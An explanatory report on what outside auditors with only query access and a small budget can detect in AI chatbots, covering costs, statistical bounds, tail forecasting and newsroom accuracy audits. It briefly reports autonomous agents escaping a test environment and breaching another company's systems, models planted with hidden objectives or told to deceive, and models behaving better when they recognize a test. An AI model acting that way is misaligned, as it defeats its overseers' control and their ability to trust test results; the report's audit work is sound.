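# What an auditor with only black-box access and a small budget can reliably detect

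## What a black-box audit is and what a small budget buys

An audit of an AI system systematically checks it against a standard the auditor has stated, which may come from a law, a professional norm or the developer's own claims about the product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and make systems more transparent. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, reports that Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines an audit more narrowly, as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system". A black-box audit fits this narrower definition because the auditor only sends inputs and reasons from the pattern of text replies. A consumer group might send a bank's chatbot a few hundred questions about overdraft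 fees and count the wrong answers.

Black-box auditing is older than AI. Social scientists studying discrimination sent employers job applications that were identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name, and counted the callbacks. When companies began to sell software that ranks and scores people, researchers and reporters examined that from outside too. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount the dispute over it in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The news organization ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores satisfied a different notion of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the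 same data because they applied different standards, so an auditor needs to settle on a standard first. Legislators have since taken up auditing, with mixed results. New York City passed a law in 2021 that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), judges its scope too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

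### Who audits from outside, and why they only have queries

Outside auditors include journalists, academics, civil-society groups, small regulators and business customers who want to check what they are buying. Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by the access they typically get. A company's internal teams see the whole system, while regulators and trusted third parties see some of its internals. Outside researchers, civil-society groups and ordinary users can only test inputs and outputs.

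*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party assessment of leading AI companies as of December 2025. It found that most evaluators received only black-box access through an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends text to a model. Participation was voluntary, and deeper access was granted under private contracts whose terms were rarely public.

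Companies have reasons to refuse auditors more than black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and personal data, and note that outsiders can misuse even an API, for example to extract training data or copy a model's abilities into a cheaper one. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Some auditors already work inside companies, but their access can still be limited. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven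 questions agreed in advance, and according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved.

### Four levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the returned text. A reporter who asks a chatbot the same question about tenants' rights in fifty different wordings is using black-box access.

Gray-box access gives the auditor some extra information or control. For example, some APIs return the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model answers "yes" to two loan applicants, the text is identical, but the auditor may see from the log-probabilities that "yes" had a probability of 95% for one applicant and 55% for the other.

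White-box access means access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and internal activations, including the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. An auditor with this access can check whether a little fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses this check as an example of when white-box access is worthwhile.

Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents, logs and staff around the model. For example, an auditor with this access might read the company's internal test reports and then interview the engineers who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, because an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none.

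These levels are starting to appear in policy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) matches black-, gray- and white-box access to three readings of "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It suggests black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models. Whether black-box access is ever enough for a rigorous audit is disputed.

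An auditor can have different access to the same model depending on how they reach it. A consumer chat product such as ChatGPT adds a system prompt (hidden instructions that the company places before the user's message) and often filters and tools such as web search. A developer API leaves out much of this and lets the auditor send thousands of prompts automatically. It may also offer gray-box extras, but the provider can withdraw them, as OpenAI did when it closed its fine-tuning service to new users. A downloadable model gives the auditor white-box access on their own hardware, usually without the training data, but they can learn little from it about the products that other companies build on it.

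Chat products and their APIs give measurably different results. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, once through the chat website and once through the nearest matching API. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Copying publicly circulated system prompts into the API, or changing its settings, did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model, so different versions may explain part of the gap. This matters little to an outside auditor, who cannot confirm the versions either.

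This qualifies a claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. They are faithful to the system as reached through a particular interface on a particular day. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that AI systems are well suited to this kind of audit because they are easy to query repeatedly. Chat products are harder to audit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls them difficult and costly to study, although they are what most chatbot users encounter, and warns that companies often update models without announcing it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries per three-hour window to respect the providers' limits. At that pace, 10,000 queries take 200 hours, or more than eight days around the clock.

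### The reference auditor and the bill

To make costs easier to compare, this report assumes a reference auditor with text-only API access, enough money for 10,000 short queries, and two person-weeks (80 hours) of staff time.

Suppose a short query uses 300 input tokens and 200 output tokens, or roughly 225 words in and 150 words out. 10,000 such queries use 3 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the queries would cost 3 × $2 + 2 × $10 = $26. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per token, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

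Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill it as output even when the customer cannot read it. The last column below assumes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. The price for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from its product page on Anthropic's site, and the others come from OpenAI's price list.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 short queries | Same, with reasoning |
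|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.30 | $11.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $26 | $226 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $104 | $904 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $130 | $1,130 |

Staff time costs more than any of these. Somebody has to choose the standard, write the prompts, check that they test what they should, and analyze the results. If an hour of work costs the auditor's employer $50, a modest assumption for skilled staff in a rich country, 80 hours cost $4,000, about 150 times the bill for GPT-6.1 Sol.

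At 30 seconds per reply, a person needs 83 hours to grade 10,000 replies, slightly more than the reference auditor has for the whole project. So most auditors will use another model for grading. If the question, reply and grading instructions total 600 tokens and the verdict takes 20, grading all 10,000 replies with GPT-6.1 Sol costs $14.

The auditor then has to check the grader. Wang and colleagues extracted and graded answers with fixed rules and a small language model, then reviewed 1,280 items by hand. The human and automatic readings agreed on 98.7%. At 30 seconds per item, a review of that size takes nearly 11 hours. Most of their questions had a single correct choice or number. Deciding whether medical advice is dangerous takes longer, and two graders may well disagree. Even a 1.3% error rate would mislabel 130 replies out of 10,000. An auditor measuring a failure that occurs in a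 fifth of replies can tolerate that, but if the failure occurs in one reply out of a hundred, the grader's mistakes outnumber the real cases.

Models can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so careful auditors repeat each prompt. Wang and colleagues ran 1,458 prompts five times each, which took 7,290 queries per system through each channel. With 10,000 queries, the reference auditor could test one system through one channel at that depth and have 2,710 queries left over.

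Extra queries help much more with some questions than with others. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and had a neural network estimate the gap from a handful of queries. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. Detectors given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. These were toy classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures will not apply to a chatbot. The reason for the contrast probably will, since a gap between groups is a property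 of the outputs, whereas a single swapped answer can look normal.

### What it means to detect a failure reliably

A method detects a failure reliably if it has high power at a low, stated false-alarm rate. Power is the probability that the method flags a failure that is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a system without the failure.

Suppose the vendor of a city's housing chatbot promises wrong answers to at most 2% of questions about notice periods. An auditor draws 200 such questions at random and decides beforehand to raise the alarm if eight or more answers are wrong. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the auditor should expect four wrong answers, but chance alone produces eight or more in about 5% of audits (the false-alarm rate). If the true error rate is 6%, eight or more wrong answers turn up in about 92% of audits (the test's power against an error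 rate of that size).

Power depends on the size of the failure. A chatbot that errs 3% of the time also breaks the vendor's promise, but the same test catches it only about a quarter of the time. An auditor also needs to know the false-alarm rate to judge power, because a test that always raises the alarm has a power of 100%. Raising the threshold for an alarm lowers both. If the auditor waits for ten wrong answers instead of eight, the false-alarm rate drops below 1%, but power against the 6% failure drops to about 77%.

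A confidence interval estimates how large the failure rate is. Suppose the auditor sees 12 wrong answers in 200, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. If the auditor calculated intervals this way in many audits, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the whole interval lies above 2%, so the evidence goes against the vendor, but the chatbot could still be wrong on one question in ten or one in thirty.

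A budget of 10,000 queries allows fifty tests of this size. If the chatbot were exactly at its 2% limit on all fifty topics, the auditor would get two or three alarms on average. An auditor who publishes only the alarms, and not the number of tests, can make an acceptable system look bad.

In this example, the power can be calculated. For most other methods, such as open-ended questioning by a person or another model, no formula exists, and the only way to learn the power is to try the method on systems with known flaws. Researchers therefore plant flaws in a model and see which auditors find them. Goyal and colleagues cite one such contest, in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. Researchers measure the false-alarm rate by mixing unflawed copies of the model in among the flawed ones.

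Planted failures are the best evidence available, but they may not resemble accidental ones. Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on language models instructed to deceive. With full access to the models' internals, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind of lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

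## How many queries it takes to see a failure

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to a fraction p of its users' questions, and an auditor asks it n questions drawn independently at random from all the questions users ask. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are harmless and the auditor misses the failure is (1 − p)^n. If the chatbot fails on one question in 1,000 and the auditor asks 300, that probability is 0.999^300, or about 74%.

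An auditor who sees no failures in n queries wants to know how large the failure rate p could still be. The conventional answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, for trials in which no patient had suffered a given side effect.

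| Queries, all clean | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound, with 100 million daily queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 97% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 0.03% | 30,000 |

So the reference auditor can spend the whole budget, see no failures, and still be unable to rule out 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, since the bound is only the worst rate reasonably compatible with the evidence. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million queries without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic and would cost $780,000 at the GPT-6.1 Sol price of $26 per 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about developers' own testing: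 people use these models so much that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen regularly after release.

Most existing test suites have fewer than 3,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same formula to eight of them and called the result the probability of false certification. If a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, it has a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a list of 313 harmful requests, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Even the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, would miss the problem 12% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. For a failure rate of one in 100, though, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so these figures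 show what a list of a given length can detect and do not rank the suites by quality.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more queries than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version fails half as often as an old one (0.5% of the time instead of 1%). The reference auditor's budget barely covers one such comparison. An auditor using AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting the same improvement.

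All these figures assume that the auditor samples from the questions the claim is about. A clean result on a list of crude requests for bomb recipes gives no upper bound on how often the chatbot gives bad advice about insulin. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

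An auditor who looks for many kinds of failure at once also needs a looser bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected rule. With M kinds of failure, the 95% upper bound that holds for every unseen kind at once is ln(M/0.05)/n. If the reference auditor checks 10,000 replies for 50 kinds of failure and finds none, the bound is about 0.07% for each kind, more than twice the simple figure. Colombi and colleagues warn that if some kinds do turn up, setting M to the number that did not breaks the guarantee, because the auditor has then chosen the correction after seeing the data.

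### What a clean result is worth

An upper bound shows how high the failure rate could still be. Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change an observer's mind. The two hypotheses are that the model fails at some rate p and that it fails at half that rate, the reduction safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one, or ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n for n queries. Multiplying the prior odds that the model fails at rate p by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

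For 520 prompts and a worse rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. An observer who initially gave the worse hypothesis a 50% probability would now give it 44%. With the reference auditor's 10,000 queries, the ratio drops to 0.007 and the probability falls below 1%. But if the worse rate is one in 10,000, the same 10,000 clean queries lower the probability only from 50% to 38%.

For small p, shifting the odds by a factor of k takes roughly 2 × ln(k)/p clean queries. Kaur suggests choosing k by how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a factor of 100. That takes 915 queries if the harm rate p is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The reference auditor's budget covers only the first two.

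The formula also gives the harm rate below which no affordable benchmark can certify safety. If the most an auditor can afford is 100,000 prompts, the limit Kaur uses, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even 100,000 clean replies cannot halve the odds. For an auditor with 10,000 queries, the floor is ten times higher, at about one in 7,200. For rarer harms, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of longer lists of prompts. An auditor can also make failures easier to detect without more queries by counting borderline replies as well as clearly harmful ones, since the combined rate is higher. A clean result then supports a claim about that broader category, not about clearly harmful replies alone.

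Kaur also works out when one observed failure is stronger evidence than a run with no failures. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts, if the worse of the two failure rates being compared is one in 1,000, a run with no failures gives 0.375 bits in the model's favor and a single failure gives 0.625 bits against it. The two are equal when the worse rate is about one in 750, and below that rate the single failure is stronger evidence. At one in 10,000, it gives 26 times as much evidence as a run with no failures. With 10,000 queries, the two are equal at about one in 14,400.

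Above the crossing rate, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. The arithmetic is right, but the two results support opposite hypotheses only up to twice that rate. Beyond that, a single failure also supports the safer hypothesis. If a model fails on one prompt in 100, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so an auditor who sees only one has reason to think the true rate is lower.

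These comparisons are all about rates. If a company instead claims that its chatbot *cannot* reveal other customers' data, a single instance refutes the claim, provided the auditor has ruled out a grading mistake. Even 10,000 clean replies would barely support it.

A long prompt list is also an inefficient way to gather evidence. Kaur generalizes the likelihood ratio to any procedure, including a skilled person who adapts each question to the last answer. If the procedure has power q1 and false-alarm rate q0, one attempt that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model has the failure by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). When q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, this factor is one ninth, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence against the failure. A fixed list aimed at a failure rate of one in 1,000 needs about 4,400 prompts with no failure to provide as much evidence.

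The advantage disappears if the procedure also succeeds against acceptable models. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.85, five unsuccessful attempts provide weaker evidence than one with the sharper procedure. This is why Kaur objects to reports that give only an attack's success rate. Attempts are also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 probes, each building on the last, has made only one attempt. To make a second, someone has to start afresh, ideally a different person.

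Kaur's values for q1 and q0 are illustrative, so the case for skilled probing depends on someone measuring them with planted failures. An auditor can plant a failure in a small downloadable model, but the power measured there may be higher than the power on the real target, particularly if the target behaves better when it recognizes a test.

### Why no sample certifies "never"

Companies sometimes claim that a system never does something. Feng and Stiller (2026) prove in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that an auditor who can only query the system cannot confirm such a claim without trying every possible input. Suppose the system always gives the same reply to the same input, and the auditor has tried all but one input without seeing a failure. A second system that behaves identically except that it fails on the remaining input would have given the auditor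 the same replies. Any rule that declares the first system safe at this point would also wrongly declare the second one safe. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help, because the choices can depend only on the replies, which are the same for both systems.

An auditor can test every possible input to some products. A benefits calculator with four menus of ten options each has 10,000 possible inputs, which is exactly the reference auditor's budget. This is impossible for products that accept free text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so even trying every prompt once would miss some failures.

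Feng and Stiller also measured how much a partial check misses. They trained open-weight Qwen3 models to memorize fictitious 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each secret they wrote 4,096 prompts, combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the model should play. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones leaked. Of 48 combinations of model and secret, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have missed every leak in 41% of the leaking cases.

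Most of the misses came from secrets that leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, the auditor's chance of finding it equals the fraction of prompts tried, so a 95% chance requires 3,892 queries. An auditor who tries 256 prompts and sees no leak can say with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak.

Choosing prompts more cleverly hardly changed this. Feng and Stiller tried one rule that favored features that had already produced leaks, and another that spread the queries evenly over the features. At 256 queries, both typically missed about 43% of the leaking cases. The first rule has no features to favor until a query finds a leak. After that, it recovered on average about 28% of the known leaking prompts, against an expected 6% for random choice, so this kind of feedback is useful for mapping a failure that the auditor has already found.

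Even the complete check depended on how the prompts were batched. The researchers ran it once with prompts sent one at a time and once in batches of eight. Of the 2,658 combinations of prompt and target that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. One target that was safe with single prompts became unsafe with batches. API customers can't control how the provider batches requests, so an exhaustive check through an API describes only the replies on that occasion. Where the developer allows it, a better way to ensure that a model never returns a forbidden output is a trusted filter that replaces every such output with a harmless one. The guarantee then comes from the design, but an auditor needs more than black-box access to confirm that the filter is there.

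### When 10,000 prompts are worth 1,500

The formulas so far treat every query as an independent draw. Real queries are rarely independent, because auditors write a few hundred templates and produce variants of each. If a chatbot answers one question about tenancy deposits correctly, it will probably answer 19 rewordings of it correctly too, so the rewordings add little information.

The standard correction, which Kaur borrows from survey sampling, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. The prompts count as independent if r is 0, but if r is 1, each group counts as a single prompt because all its results are the same. Suppose the reference auditor writes 500 questions in 20 versions each, and r is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about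 1,500 independent ones.

The rule of three would then suggest an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.03%. But Kaur warns that the correction was designed for the variance of an average, and recommends that auditors who report a bound model the grouping itself. Kaur's suggested model lets the failure rate vary between groups according to a beta distribution. Under that model, a clean result on these 10,000 prompts gives a bound of about 0.1%, which is lower than the corrected 0.2% but still more than three times the naive 0.03%.

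Sampling several responses to the same prompt also creates groups. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but the card counts only prompts, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from it. The per-prompt rate has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

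New prompts are therefore usually a better use of money than repeats for an auditor looking for rare failures. If the reference auditor asks 2,000 questions five times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.8, the 10,000 queries provide about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. The auditor still needs repeats to learn how consistent a model is.

Counting is even harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can retry a step that fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at each stage of a dangerous task and record whether it passes that stage. The implications of a clean result depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each one a tenth of the time. The agent has less than a 1% chance of finishing within 100 attempts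 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but it almost certainly finishes if it keeps its progress.

The researchers applied this to a published record from 2024 in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. If failures erase all progress, those 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

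### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A single reply shows only whether the failure happened that time. A model that refuses a request every time an auditor tries it might still comply twice if asked 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a failure its elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

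The method estimates the elicitation probability P of each query in a test set and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln P). It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect these points to fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

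Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on these axes means it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or roughly one failure in 460 tries. The worst of 100,000 should fail about once in 60 tries, and an auditor can make this forecast even if the test set produced no failures.

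Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. When forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, the extrapolation was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of 2,000 or more.

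For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's log-probabilities. The key-word version also requires being able to write the start of the model's reply. Both kinds of access are gray-box. An auditor who sees only text has to send each query many times and count the harmful replies. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. They found that the forecasts were still accurate, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

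A million short replies would cost about $2,600 from GPT-6.1 Sol, a hundred times the reference auditor's query bill. With 10,000 queries, the auditor could ask 100 prompts 100 times each, but a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries would almost certainly show no failures. Fitting the forecast line requires ten prompts with an estimated elicitation probability above zero, so an auditor who sees only text can use this method only if at least ten of the prompts fail at least once. The forecast then estimates how much more often the worst prompt will fail among those sent by many more users.

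The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues never checked the method beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found it unreliable on real prompts. They took messages to a chatbot that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

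Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The points may also follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious cause for an auditor is that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that is far more dangerous than the rest. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the miss formula, a test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolation reduces the number of queries needed to measure how bad the known kinds of prompt can get, but the auditor still has to sample each kind at least once.

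*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to the other 70%. The set consisted of 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases, and was split at random. Almost every request in the larger part therefore had a paraphrase in the smaller part, and no kind of prompt was missing. This overlap may explain why the forecasts were reliable.

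In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write replies of 20,000 tokens or more, using a method that needs only text and fits the reference auditor's budget. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They then generated variants of these prompts, accepting only those whose replies also reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated the step with cutoffs of 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last group, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated overall probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The process took 3,700 queries, and random sampling with the same budget would have produced one such reply on average.

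This works only for failures that come in degrees, because the auditor must be able to tell which harmless replies came closest to failing. Length is easy to measure, but there is no obvious score for how close a polite refusal came to being a leak. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens generated with the help of a small model, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are meant for comparing models under identical conditions and are not estimates of how often users will encounter the problem.

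Developers can estimate that more directly because they have their users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations from earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and finalized its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any post-release data. The method can only count failures that it samples, so it too becomes less precise as failures get rarer. An outside auditor can copy it on a small scale with public collections of chats. If 10,000 conversations produce no failures, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound applies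 to the people whose chats are in the collection, who may not resemble the product's users.

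## Estimating error rates and gaps between groups from a sample

The most common cheap audit estimates how often a chatbot gets something wrong. The auditor asks a set of questions, grades the answers and reports the share that fail. This works best for failures that occur in at least a few percent of answers, because a few hundred questions are then enough for a usable estimate.

Suppose a consumer group wants to know how often an airline's chatbot misinforms passengers about refunds. It first needs questions like those passengers ask, which it might take from complaint letters, forums or search data. Before seeing any replies, it writes down the correct answers and decides what counts as an error, so graders can't adjust the standard to the replies. It asks each question in a new conversation, because earlier messages affect later replies. It saves the full text, the links and the date.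 Graders then compare each reply with the answer key. If the group is testing several chatbots, it hides their names from the graders.

If 60 of 400 replies are wrong, the estimated error rate p is 15%. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 11.5% to 18.5%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. The 400 queries cost about a dollar at the GPT-6.1 Sol price, but grading the replies takes 33 hours if a grader needs five minutes for each.

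Auditors can also generate questions and answer keys automatically. The Open Data Institute (ODI) produced more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the UK government's website and tested 11 models on them. Generating a large set this way is cheap, but the questions reflect what the website covers, which may not be what people ask.

### What newsroom audits found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large audit of this kind with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and most broadcasters translated them. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which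 assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions of its own. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Several answers named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and one of these, from Copilot, also gave the date he died. The 20% figure is the relevant one for how often assistants get facts wrong, since the sourcing category includes correct answers that had no links.

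If the 2,709 answers were independent, the 95% interval around 45% would run from about 43% to 47%. But they came from only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each, and some questions were much harder than others. For example, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. That spread suggests a correlation of roughly 0.05 between answers to the same question. The survey-sampling correction for grouped prompts then reduces the 2,709 answers to the equivalent of about 500, and the interval widens to between 41% and 49%. Even this wider interval applies only to questions like these 30. The organizers favored stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, though they did not choose the questions for difficulty.

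The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, with 26% at one and 67% at another. Each set contained about 120 answers, so chance alone should have produced a range of roughly 36% to 54%. The rest of the variation could come from differences between languages and websites, or from some newsrooms grading more strictly than others. Each broadcaster graded only its own answers, so the data cannot separate these explanations, and the EBU warns against using the results to compare countries.

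The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. The graders noted incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that the request itself may have caused this. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers, and excluding Gemini lowers the headline figure from 45% to about 34%. People who ask about the news without naming a broadcaster may see fewer of these sourcing errors.

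The BBC had run a similar audit about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The 95% interval for this drop is 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, auditors had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, which made them less likely to cover fast-moving stories, and assistants are known to struggle with those. The products also changed from mostly paid versions to free ones, which might have made the improvement look smaller. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures describe mid-2025 only.

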